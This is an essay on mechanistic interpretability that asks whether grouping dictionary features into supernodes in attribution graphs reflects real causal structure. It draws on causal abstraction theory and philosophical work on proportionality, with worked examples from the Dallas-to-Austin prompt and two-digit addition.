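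Another difference is that causal feature learning groups states of the whole set of features into classes, while a researcher groups the features themselves into supernodes. The classes might follow a rule like "either the first feature is strong or the second one is", which doesn't correspond to any total of the features' activations.

Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona also proved that, outside exceptional cases, researchers can learn these classes from observational data, as *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) explains. This matters less for a language model, because researchers can intervene on it directly. The difficulty is the number of states a group can have. Six features with only three levels each have $3^6 = 729$ combinations, and real activations vary continuously.

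### Can almost any algorithm be made to fit?

The summaries so far have been simple ones, such as sums. If any map is allowed, the test becomes too easy to pass. In the two-feature example, a researcher could write the activations side by side as a single number, so that (3, 1) becomes 31 and (1, 3) becomes 13. This number determines both $y$ and $z$, so it passes the test for a group variable, but it doesn't simplify anything. The same trick would work for any two features, related or not.

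Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result. They study maps that rewrite each layer's activations as new variables, without losing information, and assign those variables to the steps of a proposed algorithm. Researchers can then intervene on a step by changing its variables and converting them back into activations. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any neural network that performs the task.

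The proof covers interventions that use values some input could produce, and it makes five assumptions:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs, as there are for text;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- every layer has some set of activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps;
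- the network gives the correct answers.

Roughly, because each input produces unique activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input, itself run the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network, and choose activations that make the network give the required output.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two larger sizes learn the task. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models had learned nothing, so the score can't be evidence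 that they used the algorithm.

According to Sutter and colleagues, one limit to this result is that the problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear maps. In their tests, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's improvement at the task and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

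The other limit is generalisation. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since it relies on perfect information about the network and its activations. Their learned maps worked on new sentences, but failed when those sentences used names not seen in training. Testing a map on data substantially different from its training data is therefore a useful safeguard, but researchers still have to decide how complicated a map to allow.

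A milder version of this problem arose earlier in the theory of causal abstraction. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) shows that the older definition, exact transformation, can accept a simple model that lacks a causal link present in the detailed one. According to the paper, the stricter definitions of Beckers and Halpern resolve this. Those definitions tie the map between interventions to the map between states, but they don't limit how complicated the latter can be. Constructive abstraction restricts the map between states more, by requiring each variable in the simple model to be computed from a separate group of the original variables. Sutter and colleagues' result depends on transforming the activations before grouping them.

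Supernodes are less exposed to the objection than these learned maps. The researcher groups a fixed list of features and usually summarises them with a sum, so the summary can do little hidden computation. The dictionary is also a learned rewriting of the model's activations, but it is trained to reconstruct them sparsely and accurately, not to match an algorithm that someone already has in mind.

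Researchers still have some freedom to make a diagram fit, because they choose the groups, the steering factors and the layers. To help gauge how much this matters, they could form control groups of the same size from randomly chosen active features, allow the same choice of factors and layers, and count how often these groups appear to confirm a diagram.

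## Does the need for grouping show that dictionary features are too fine-grained?

Ameisen and colleagues discuss feature splitting under the heading "Features at the Wrong Level of Abstraction". They describe split features as "in some sense too specific" and supernodes as an ad hoc workaround. This suggests that if researchers have to merge features before a graph makes sense, the features must be narrower than the causes that matter, which lie at a more abstract level than the dictionary's features.

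The best support for this inference is the philosophical idea of proportionality, which says that a cause should include what makes a difference to the effect and leave out what doesn't. But this support is weaker than it looks, mainly because the standard example of proportionality involves alternatives that exclude each other, whereas the features in a supernode are active together.

### Red or scarlet?

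Stephen Yablo introduced proportionality in 1992 with the example of a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. We could say that she pecked because the target was red or because it was scarlet.

The target was both red and scarlet. But Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson one, and someone told only that the scarlet colour caused the peck wouldn't learn this. Yablo prefers "red", and even claims that the statement about scarlet is false in this case. A cause can also be too broad. Sophie ignores blue targets, so "because the target was coloured" wouldn't adequately explain the peck.

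James Woodward adapted the idea to interventionism, the view that a cause is something we could change in order to change its effect. His 2010 version, which Blanchard (2020) quotes in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, has two conditions. An explanation should give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and it should draw only those distinctions that matter to the effect. Here is how five descriptions of Sophie's target compare:

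| Distinction drawn | Problem |
|---|---|
| Scarlet or not scarlet | Wrongly implies that she ignores other reds |
| Scarlet or cyan | Gives no information about any other colour |
| Every shade separately | Accurate, but most of the distinctions make no difference |
| Red or not red | None |
| Coloured or not coloured | Wrongly implies that she pecks at blue |

In 2012, Shapiro and Sober objected to requiring a causal claim to be proportional in order to be true. Suppose a quantity $X$ determines $Y$, and $Y$ is 6 when $X$ is 3 or 22. If $X$ is 3, it seems absurd to deny that this caused $Y$ to be 6 just because 22 would have had the same effect.

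Woodward agrees in *Proportionality* (2021), a post about his book *Causation with a Human Face*. He treats proportionality as a matter of degree and distinguishes false causal claims from those that omit something. The claim that Sophie pecks at anything coloured is false, while the claim about scarlet omits that other reds would have worked too. A claim that omits something can still be true, but one that omits less is better, other things being equal.

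According to Blanchard, Woodward's newer version also drops the condition against unnecessary distinctions. Under that version, a full list of shades, with Sophie's response to each, is as good an explanation as the coarser "red or not red". Blanchard isn't entirely convinced and suspects that "red" may still be the better explanation.

For attribution graphs, this disagreement matters more than whether scarlet is a cause. If Woodward's newer version is right, an accurate graph of separate features isn't a worse explanation than a supernode diagram, although it may be much harder to read. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) counts one generalisation as explaining more than another if we can use it to answer more questions about what would have happened had things been different. By that standard, the feature graph could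 even be the better explanation, because we can use it to work out what happens if we turn off only the Texan law feature, which we can't do with a diagram that has a single "Texas" box. Gebharter acknowledges that other measures of explanatory power might give different results.

### When the details stop mattering

Woodward's later work, *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, offers a more useful test for supernodes, which he calls conditional irrelevance. The test is for when we can replace many detailed variables with a few higher-level ones. The details must affect the outcome, but once we fix the higher-level variables, changing the details without changing those variables should not affect the outcome.

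If $m$ and $m'$ are two settings of the detailed variables, $M$ is the higher-level summary and $E$ is the outcome, the condition is

$$E(do(m)) = E(do(m')) \quad \text{whenever} \quad M(m) = M(m')$$

For Sophie, the summary is whether the target is red. Changing the target from scarlet to crimson doesn't change the summary, so she still pecks. For a supernode, the summary is usually the total activation, and the condition, as before, is that every way of reaching a given total must have the same effect. Conditional irrelevance adds a reason why the details can legitimately be left out, which is that they affect the outcome only by changing the summary.

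*Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's 2018 account, argues that higher-level facts can make some lower-level details irrelevant while others continue to matter. The "Texas" group in Gemma-2-2B, whose features are spread over many layers, is a likely example. Given the group's total activation, it may not matter how much comes from a feature about Texan law and how much from one about Texan cities. But it should matter which layers the activation is in, because a feature in layer 20 can't affect anything that reads from layer 10.

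Someone who accepts a group as a cause can also accept that it affects individual features, not just other groups. Woodward (2020), in *Downward Causation and Levels*, defends causation from higher levels to lower ones. On this view, the "Texas" group could be a cause of a particular "say Austin" feature's activation.

### The argument from grouping

With these ideas, we can state the argument for a higher causal level more carefully:

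1. A good explanation of an output leaves out differences that make no difference to it.
2. The differences among the features in a supernode make no difference to the output.
3. So the supernode, rather than any one of its features, is the proportionate cause of the output.
4. Researchers need supernodes in graph after graph, so dictionary features are generally too fine-grained.

The exact mix of "Digital" features in the acronym graph, like the shade of red, seems not to affect the outcome. If the prompt had said "digital" in lower case, a different mix might have been active, but the model would probably still have written "DAG".

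Yet even this group isn't proportionate. If the made-up organisation had been the National Dynamic Analytics Group, the model would presumably have written "DAG" as well. The label "Digital" is too specific to cover that case, just as "scarlet" is too specific to cover crimson. The fact that the word starts with D makes the difference, and the "say D_" group is the closest thing to that fact in the diagram. A researcher who cared only about proportionality would have no reason to draw the "Digital" box. Ameisen and colleagues keep it because they also want to show where the D comes from.

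The first premise is also stronger than Woodward's newer view supports. If a good explanation *may* leave out irrelevant differences but doesn't have to, we can conclude only that researchers may cite the supernode. This would justify the diagrams without showing that anything is wrong with the features.

### How general should the cause be?

An argument for more general causes also needs a limit on how general they can be. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the interventionist account doesn't have one. Suppose Sophie also pecks when someone tickles her or offers her food. "She was shown a red target, tickled or fed" then covers more of the conditions for pecking than "she was shown a red target", so it seems more proportional. But it is a poor explanation of why she pecked just now. Franklin-Hall concludes that the account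 leads to explanations that are either too low-level or so general that they are "virtually vacuous".

A researcher could similarly put every feature in an attribution graph that raises the logit for "Austin" into one box labelled "reasons to say Austin". The box might predict the answer very well, but readers would learn nothing from it about states or capitals.

Blanchard replies that interventionists want explanations to identify changes that would have prevented the effect, and that the longer list is worse at this. Turning the target cyan is one way of making it non-red, so "red" includes all the information in "scarlet rather than cyan" and covers other colours too. The list doesn't cover "red" in the same way, because we can infer from it that Sophie wouldn't have pecked if the target weren't red and nobody had tickled or fed her, but not whether changing the colour alone would have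 been enough. She might have pecked because of a tickle.

Blanchard traces the difference to whether the merged circumstances exclude one another. A target can't be scarlet and crimson at once, so "red" merges alternatives. But a target can be red while someone tickles Sophie, so the list merges distinct conditions that could occur in any combination. Covering more alternatives makes an explanation more proportional, while adding distinct conditions makes it neither more nor less so.

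He then adds a principle to explain why the list is worse. Other things being equal, an explanation shouldn't point to changes that would have had no effect. The list suggests that preventing a tickle or a feeding might have stopped the peck, but nobody had tickled or fed Sophie, so preventing either would have changed nothing.

Blanchard restricts his account to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, he thinks it is fine to list every cause. An attribution graph explains a single output, so his account applies to it. But a general explanation of when Haiku outputs "during" might reasonably include a long list of narrow features.

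### Alternatives or partners?

Blanchard's distinction is a problem for the argument from grouping, because the features in a supernode aren't alternatives. An attribution graph shows only active features, so all the members of a supernode are active on the same prompt. It is also logically possible for them to be active in other combinations. In this respect, merging two Texas features is more like merging a red target with a tickle that also happened than like merging scarlet and crimson.

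Suppose the logit for "Austin" is 3.5 higher than the logit for "Sacramento", and two Texas features contribute 3 and 1 to this difference.

| Features turned off | Lead of "Austin" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.5 | Austin |
| The first | 0.5 | Austin |
| The second | 2.5 | Austin |
| Both | −0.5 | Sacramento |

Turning off either feature alone doesn't change the answer, but turning off both does. This is a good reason to treat them as a group. A researcher who tested the features one at a time might wrongly conclude that Texas played no part in the choice of city.

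But it isn't a reason to call the features too fine-grained. If two people push a car, an explanation that mentions only one of them is incomplete, but it isn't too detailed. Each Texas feature is similarly a partial cause. This fits Ameisen and colleagues' suggestion that a feature captures only part of a working component. Grouping partial causes makes the cause bigger but, unlike moving from "scarlet" to "red", doesn't make it more general.

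Each feature also remains a cause. Blanchard describes a measure that passes if at least one of two people votes for it, and both do. Changing either vote alone wouldn't change the result, but interventionists still count each vote as a cause, because it would have made a difference if the other person had voted against the measure. The two Texas features meet the same condition, because when either one is off, turning off the other changes the answer.

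Researchers can use Blanchard's principle about ineffective changes to help decide which features belong in the group. Suppose a researcher added a third feature that had no effect on the answer, whether the other two were on or off. The smaller group would be the better explanation, because the larger one would include a change that does nothing. Steering the whole group can't reveal such a feature, so researchers would need to turn off each member alone, and then again with various other members already off.

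The argument is stronger when different features fill the same role on different prompts, as the "during" features do. For explaining what those prompts have in common, a general "say 'during'" feature would be better than the narrow ones, which are rather like shades of red. So comparing prompts gives some evidence that features are too narrow, but the size of the groups in any one graph does not.

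Blanchard's account clearly supports another kind of coarsening. In one of his examples, Suzy breaks a window with a rock thrown at 3.8 metres per second, when any speed above 3 would have been enough. "Faster than 3" is a better explanation than the exact speed. Similarly, if the model outputs "Austin" whenever a certain feature's activation is above 3, an explanation of the answer can omit the exact value of 3.8. This coarsens the values a feature can take but doesn't change which features are in the dictionary.

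### The right level depends on the question

A group can be the proportionate cause of one thing but not of another. In the example with two Texas features, only the pair makes a difference to which city the model names. But each feature makes its own difference to the lead of 3.5, 3 for one and 1 for the other, so merging them would lose information about why the lead is that size.

The answer also depends on which alternative we compare the output with. We need the features for Texas to explain why Haiku's output was "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", but we need the features that make it produce a capital to explain why the output was "Austin" rather than "Texas". For the second comparison, a single unit may be enough, as it usually was when Arora and colleagues steered one "say a capital" neuron in Llama. The other neurons in the group may also have contributed, but the explanation doesn't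 have to mention them.

The right level of detail can also change with the prompt. *Why is abstraction useful?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a program that returns one of two variables depending on a condition. The condition determines which variable is relevant, so there may be no single summary that leaves out the right details every time. Language models contain many cases like this. A dictionary with only one feature for "DIGITAL" and "digital" would suit the acronym prompt but fail on a prompt that asked for an exact copy.

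Ross reaches a similar conclusion about explanations in biology. The relevant causal factors may be at a low, middle or high level, and that level determines how much detail an explanation should include. If the same is true of language models, no single level above the dictionary contains all the relevant causes. Researchers would have to find the right level for each prompt and each contrast, which is roughly what they do when they group features by hand.

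Some grouping may have little to do with causes. Ameisen and colleagues describe managing "cognitive load" as one of the basic challenges of interpretability, and say they find it "convenient" to group nodes for visualisation and analysis. A graph of 55 nodes would be hard to follow even if every node represented a cause at exactly the right grain, so grouping nodes to make a graph readable is not evidence that the features are too fine-grained.

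Bontly made a related objection to proportionality in 2005. According to *Proportionality*, he and others suggest that the proportionality constraint is at best pragmatic, arising from how people use language rather than from causation itself. For example, saying that a scarlet target made Sophie peck seems to imply that the exact shade mattered. The statement might mislead a listener but still be an accurate causal claim.

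Some evidence suggests that people prefer proportionate causes. Woodward cites experiments by Lien and Cheng from 2000 that found that similar considerations strongly influence causal judgements, though in 2021 he knew of no studies that had asked people about the pigeon. So readers may find "Texas" a more satisfying cause than a list of six features partly because of how people think about causes. This is a good reason to draw the diagram that way, but it doesn't show whether the model itself has a component that corresponds to the box.

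Researchers could test whether a group reflects causal structure or only makes the diagram easier to read by changing its mix of features while keeping the total fixed. A group that only improves readability will probably fail this test.

### Groups that redraw a boundary

"Red" is more general than "scarlet" because it includes everything scarlet and more. Some supernodes aren't more general than their features in this way. For example, the "Michael Jordan" label covers only one of the two facets of the mixed "synergy" feature.

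Suppose, to simplify, that one feature in the group responds to Michael Jordan and "synergy", and another responds to Michael Jordan and a few other celebrities. Merging them the way red merges its shades would produce a category covering Michael Jordan, "synergy" and the other celebrities. The label covers only Michael Jordan, which is what the two features share, so it is narrower than either feature.

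The mixed feature is too coarse in this respect, because it combines two unrelated things that the label separates again. A dictionary can therefore have too many features for one concept and also have a feature in the same group that covers too much. Calling the features "too fine-grained" describes only part of this problem, and making every feature more general would make the overly broad ones worse.

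On the basketball prompt, the mixture does little harm because "synergy" doesn't appear, so the researcher can reasonably treat all of the feature's activation as coming from Michael Jordan. But an intervention acts on the whole feature, not just the facet named in its label. If a prompt contained both Michael Jordan and "synergy", turning off the feature at both words would disturb both, and the experiment would no longer test only the labeled facet.

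The facet is also an interpretation of why the feature is active, and the diagram's formula for link strength doesn't include it. So two researchers could compute identical arrows from a group and still disagree about what the group represents. To resolve the disagreement, they would need a dictionary that separated the two facets, which for this feature means a finer dictionary rather than a more general one.

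### How the model adds 36 and 59

Haiku's method for adding two numbers shows how much a coarse group can hide. Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They included "calc:" because it helped their smaller 18-layer model, and kept it for Haiku to compare the two models. With this kind of prompt, Haiku got every two-digit sum right and the smaller model got 98.6%.

Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, with one number along each axis. A feature that depends on the sum appears as diagonal lines, and one that depends on the last digits of both numbers appears as a grid of points. For these problems, the plot completely describes what the feature does.

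The simplest explanation of the output would put everything in one box, labelled "add 36 and 59", with an arrow to "95". This would be proportionate in the sense that changing either number would normally change the answer, and swapping them wouldn't. But the box wouldn't explain how the model adds.

When Haiku adds two numbers, it has features at each number for the last digit, the exact number and the rough size. These features feed three paths. One works out the last digit of the answer, and the other two estimate the sum, one with moderate precision and one with low precision.

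In the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for their combination. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup table feature because it works like one entry in an addition table. This feature promotes features for a sum that ends in 5. The other paths activate features for a sum of about 92. Together, the paths lead to a feature for sums ending in 95, and then to the answer.

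Neither kind of path has to determine the exact answer by itself. For example, if the size paths narrowed the answer to somewhere from 90 to 99 and the other path gave a last digit of 5, the answer could only be 95. Nothing in the graph looks much like carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, as the method taught in school would.

The suppression experiments support this division, since weakening one kind of path left the other mostly intact. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in "36", the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit.

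Steering features further along the path had a different effect. When the researchers steered the 6+9 features negatively, the model's predictions spread over a range of about 5. Doing the same to the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range, perhaps because the features for a sum of about 92 were still active. These results are consistent with the rest of the model still representing the approximate answer. Steering a single "addition" supernode would have shown only that the model adds less accurately when those features are disrupted.

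Here too, the explanation depends on which other answer we compare 95 with. We need the last-digit path to explain why the answer was 95 rather than 98, and the estimates of size to explain why it was 95 rather than 65. Grouping both into one supernode would hide this difference.

Grouping is still useful for addition. The 18-layer model has 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit problems, too many to follow in one diagram. Ameisen and colleagues sorted the features by role into those that detect a number, those that look up a combination and those that represent a property of the sum. They found that most connections made sense in these terms. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier described how language models add as a "bag of heuristics". The connections show that the heuristics build on one another, and that almost none of the features represents the complete answer until the last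 few layers. But Ameisen and colleagues had to examine the individual features before they could choose these roles.

It is easy to choose the wrong label. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled a 6+9 feature "the sum ends in 5". Adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 always gives a sum ending in 5, so the feature's top examples would fit both labels. The plots distinguish them clearly, because a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 problems, including those that add numbers ending in 7 and 8, while a 6+9 feature should be active on at most 200.

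A researcher with the wrong label would naturally group the 6+9 feature with the features for sums ending in 5. On this prompt, the argument from grouping would approve. All of these features are active, and all of them push the model towards an answer that ends in 5, so the difference between them seems to make no difference to the output. Conditional irrelevance might not raise an objection either. To the extent that the 6+9 feature works by activating the others, it stops mattering to the answer once we fix their activations. (It also promotes answers ending in 5 directly, so it wouldn't become completely irrelevant.)

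But one of these features helps to cause the others. Putting them in the same box would remove the arrow between them, and the diagram would run straight from the two digits to the last digit of their sum. No single feature can produce that result directly, so the diagram would leave out the lookup step that makes the addition possible.

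## How much does the explanation depend on who groups the features?

Researchers can check a feature's label against every possible input only in special cases like addition, so most groupings depend on the researcher's judgement at several points.

### Where judgement comes in

Before grouping features, a researcher decides which nodes to consider. An attribution graph normally contains only active features, but sometimes the explanation is that a feature was off. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Haiku and the features for familiar names that suppress them. To explain why the model makes something up about a person, a researcher has to ask why the "can't answer" features stayed off. The team identified features like these by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented Michael Batkin. A researcher who traced only one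 prompt might not have found these features to group.

The researcher also chooses which facet the features in a group must share. On the Dallas prompt, the feature for Texan law clearly belongs with Texas, but a question about which courts would hear a case in Dallas would make both of its facets, Texas and law, relevant.

Whoever groups the features also chooses how broad each group is. In their survey of circuits research, Lindsey and colleagues describe how models predict a word that rhymes with "bent". Features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" all seem to contribute, along with features for the "-ent" rhyme. A single box labelled "rhymes with bent" would suggest that the model represents the rhyme as one thing, while separate boxes would suggest that several rough rules jointly pick out the right words. Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know whether the model really combines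 rough rules or the transcoder has split one feature into several.

Finally, the researcher has to label each group and decide what to omit. In the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues link to, one box is labeled "preposition followed by place name". Another annotator might have left those features out as routine grammar.

### Two groupings of the same features

An invented part of the Dallas graph shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose four features are active on the word "Dallas", with these effects on the logits for two capitals:

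| Feature responds to | Effect on "Austin" | Effect on "Atlanta" |
|---|---|---|
| Cities in Texas | 2.0 | 0 |
| Texan law | 1.0 | 0 |
| Southern states | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Southern cities | 0.7 | 0.7 |

One researcher groups the first two features as "Texas" and the other two as "the South". In this diagram, identifying the state leads the model to "Austin", while identifying the region promotes both capitals equally.

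Another researcher merges all four features into "Southern states". The merger fits the usual guidelines, because all four are active on the same word and none has a negative effect on either capital. But the graph no longer shows the Texas step, so a reader would conclude that the model places Dallas in a region with many capitals and then somehow picks the right one.

Both researchers could run a successful steering experiment. If nothing else favours either city, "Austin" leads "Atlanta" by 3, and turning off either the "Texas" box or the merged box removes this lead. The useful experiment is to turn off only the two Southern features. Both logits then fall by 1.5 and the lead stays at 3, so the Southern features don't contribute to Austin's lead. The second researcher probably wouldn't try this, because those two features don't have their own box.

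The merged group could still be the better choice for explaining why the model didn't say "Sacramento". If none of the four features affects "Sacramento", together they put "Austin" 4.5 ahead of it. The Southern features contribute 1.5 of that, which is a reason to include them. So the two researchers may disagree because they are explaining different things.

A label can also change the explanation without changing any numbers. If the second researcher had called the merged box "Texas", the diagram would seem to confirm that the model identifies the state first.

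Completeness and replacement scores can't show which grouping is better, because they depend on which features are grouped and not on how those features are divided into groups. Both researchers grouped the same four features, so their scores would be identical.

### A human grouping and an automatic one

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, compare a person's grouping of the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B with one from their automatic method, which sorts features by how they respond to a few related prompts. The human graph appears to be the one that Hanna and colleagues link to, whose web address records every group. The two sets of boxes overlap only partly:

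| Role | Human groups (nodes) | Automatic groups |
|---|---|---|
| The word "capital" | capital (5) | capital |
| The word "state" | state (2) | state |
| Dallas | none | Dallas |
| Texas | Texas (6) | Texas, Say (Texas) |
| Producing a capital | capital cities / say a capital city (4) | Say (capital) |
| Austin | none | Austin, Say (Austin) |
| Grammar | preposition followed by place name (2) | none |

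Birardi and Paulo give the number of features in the human graph as 21 in one place and 22 in another, probably because one feature is active on both "Dallas" and "is" and can be counted once or twice. The annotator put it in the "Texas" group at "Dallas" but left it ungrouped at "is". Of the 22 nodes, 19 are in groups.

The automatic method grouped 458 of the 1,182 features it considered. Its completeness was 0.83 and its replacement score was 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human graph. Its scores were higher mostly because it covered more of the graph, with about 22 times as many features. It is more surprising that the human annotator reached a completeness of 0.70 with so few.

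The scores may not be strictly comparable either. The feature numbers in the human graph are all below 16,384, but the automatic graph includes feature 74,108, which suggests that the graphs use different dictionaries. An earlier write-up by Birardi gives 0.83 and 0.53 as averages over two prompts about capitals, not as scores for Dallas alone.

A better comparison tests whether steering with the groups can change the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about cities in the 49 states other than Texas, such as Fort Wayne in Indiana, and tried to make the model answer "Austin" instead of the correct capital. They suppressed the original state's features with a factor of −2 and amplified features from the Dallas graph with a default factor of 20, searching for a better factor when 20 failed. Attention could change in these experiments, unlike in the steering experiments on Haiku.

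They also tried seven combinations of groups, covering the city, the state and the capital, separately and together. They counted a state as redirected if "Austin" appeared in the model's continuation for at least one combination.

| Features amplified | States redirected (of 49) | Average number amplified | Median factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 | 4.1 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
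| 100 most influential, ungrouped | 6 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Human features with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 | none |

The main text also reports 0 out of 49 for a "random control". The appendix has no such control for this test, so the result is probably from the version with shuffled labels.

In every row, the suppressed features came from the automatic method, averaging about 1,253 per state. No human groupings existed for the other 49 prompts. The experiment therefore compares a person and an algorithm only on which Dallas features to amplify. A person might have chosen better or worse features to suppress.

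### What the near-tie means

The difference between 40 and 38 is small enough to be chance, but the two groupings succeeded on different prompts. The human groups redirected the prompts about Kansas City, Missouri, and Fargo, North Dakota, while the automatic groups did not. Since the automatic groups had two more successes overall, they must have redirected at least four prompts that the human groups did not.

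The human-made groups worked almost as often with about four features amplified at a time instead of nearly a hundred, and they usually needed a smaller amplification factor. The human grouping is better if the aim is a short list of features that can change the answer.

But the result is weak evidence that the two groupings describe the same mechanism, because the test only checks whether the model outputs "Austin". The automatic method has groups for Austin and for saying "Austin", so amplifying them could produce the answer without any Texas step. The human graph has no such group. Only "Texas" among its five labels is specific to this prompt, so the human graph's success probably depends mainly on that group. The two methods could therefore have produced the same output by intervening at different steps.

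I think the near-tie makes it harder to treat successful steering as proof that a grouping is correct. Two quite different groupings passed the same test, and both beat the controls by a wide margin. The test can rule out a bad choice of features, but it can't show which of two reasonable diagrams is better. The test also used only one target prompt, which is well known in this field and has an unusually clear intermediate step.

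An automatic method still depends on human judgement. Birardi and Paulo adjusted their rules on pilot graphs before the main experiments, and a language model chose the concepts for the related prompts. Anyone who runs the same pipeline with the same prompts will get the same groups, but the original choices could still be wrong.

### Would two people agree?

Comparing a person with an algorithm can't measure how much two people would differ, and Birardi and Paulo had only one human-annotated graph. In a direct test, several trained researchers would receive the same pruned graph and the same question, then group the features independently.

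The Rand index is the simplest measure of how well two researchers' groupings agree. It is the share of all feature pairs that the researchers either both grouped together or both kept apart.

Suppose we add three "capital" features and three "say Austin" features to the invented example, and both researchers put each set of three in its own supernode. There are now 10 features, which form 45 pairs. The first researcher groups 8 pairs together, and the second groups those 8 and 4 more. They agree on the 8 pairs that both group together and the 33 that both keep apart, so the index is 41/45, or 0.91.

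Much of this agreement is automatic, because most pairs of features are obviously unrelated. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by subtracting the overlap we would expect by chance:

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{8 - \frac{8 \times 12}{45}}{\frac{8 + 12}{2} - \frac{8 \times 12}{45}} \approx 0.75$$

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical groupings. These researchers' groupings have a fairly high score of 0.75, but the researchers disagree about whether the model identifies Texas, the most interesting claim in the diagram. A study of agreement should therefore also compare researchers' conclusions. For example, each researcher could be asked whether the model takes an intermediate step, or which groups must be active for the answer to be "Austin".

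A study of agreement between annotators should separate disagreements about which features to include from disagreements about how to group them. Two people who each choose 20 features from a graph of several hundred might have only 10 in common. An index calculated on those 10 would miss the disagreement about which features to include, while one calculated on the whole graph would count every feature that both left out as agreement. A practical way to start would be to have other people annotate the 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that Patel and colleagues annotated.

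### When the tools lead to different explanations

Even if everyone grouped features the same way, they might get different explanations from different tools. For example, GPT-2 should complete the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 does this, and Goodfire later studied it with a cross-layer transcoder.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the transcoder's features carry out the task with a mixture of narrow rules. One feature is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it suppresses numbers below 11 and promotes larger ones. Others promote large numbers regardless of the starting year. Another promotes even numbers after an odd one, which seems to have no use in this task.

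This picture differs somewhat from the 2023 account, especially because some of the features are so narrow. Training for sparsity probably made them narrow. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* treats the results as a replication but suggests that sparse models may represent and break down a mechanism differently. A researcher could make the two accounts look more alike by grouping the narrow features into one "greater than 11" supernode, but this would hide the difference between the accounts, and we still wouldn't know which one better describes GPT-2.

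Explanations of addition have a similar problem. Some researchers find that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, while attribution graphs contain lookup features for particular pairs of digits. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like the helix, because transcoder training preserves information but not geometry. Grouping the lookup features wouldn't restore the helix, since a list of groups doesn't describe how the numbers are arranged.

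These explanations may be compatible, since separate features can cover a smooth curve in pieces. They differ in substance when they predict different results for an experiment, such as moving a number slightly along the helix to a point between two lookup features.

The Dallas prompt is more reassuring. Researchers found a Texas step in Haiku and Gemma-2-2B using transcoder features, and Arora and colleagues found one in Llama using neurons. The broad explanation therefore doesn't depend on one dictionary or one model. But the later teams were trying to replicate a published diagram, so they already knew which groups to look for. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be.

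### Safeguards against a convenient grouping

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups for Haiku before steering them. Writing down the rule behind the groups would be a stronger safeguard. For example, the rule for "Texas" might include every feature that is active on "Dallas" and whose top examples mention Texas but no other state. Such a rule would settle in advance how to treat the Southern features, and someone else could apply it to check the result.

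The researcher should also choose the steering factor and the combination of groups before testing. Birardi and Paulo tested all 2,450 ways of swapping one state for another. Steering all three kinds of group with the default factor redirected 31.4% of the swaps. Searching for a better factor increased this to 43.1%, and also choosing the best combination of groups for each swap increased it to 72.8%. The search shows what the groups can do, but 31.4% is a better guide to how well steering would work with settings chosen in advance.

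Matched random groups help show whether an effect depends on the features' meaning. Birardi and Paulo drew random features from outside the labelled groups and matched them to those groups by number and layer. Under 5% of all the state swaps with these random groups redirected the model's answer to the intended capital.

However, random groups removed the original answer in 83% of swaps, compared with 93% for the labelled groups. In the three other domains, the random groups removed it more often than the labelled ones. So if a model stops outputting "Austin" when someone suppresses the "Texas" group, that isn't enough to support the grouping. These interventions were unusually disruptive because they amplified some features as well as suppressing others, and a milder experiment might separate the two kinds of group better. But any researcher who relies on suppression needs to test random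 groups as a control.

A fair control also has to prevent the procedure from using labels to choose among the features. In an early version of the Dallas test, Birardi and Paulo selected the 21, 100 or 200 most influential features but kept their automatic labels. The procedure could use those labels to pick the best subset, and it redirected 63%, 69% and 82% of the states, which made influence alone seem to work nearly as well as grouping. When they removed the labels and steered all the selected features together, the figures fell to 6%, 12% and 2%.

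The fall after removing the labels is unlikely to be mainly due to fewer attempts, though that might explain some of it. Removing the labels left only one combination of features to try instead of seven, but with shuffled labels all seven could be tried and none ever succeeded.

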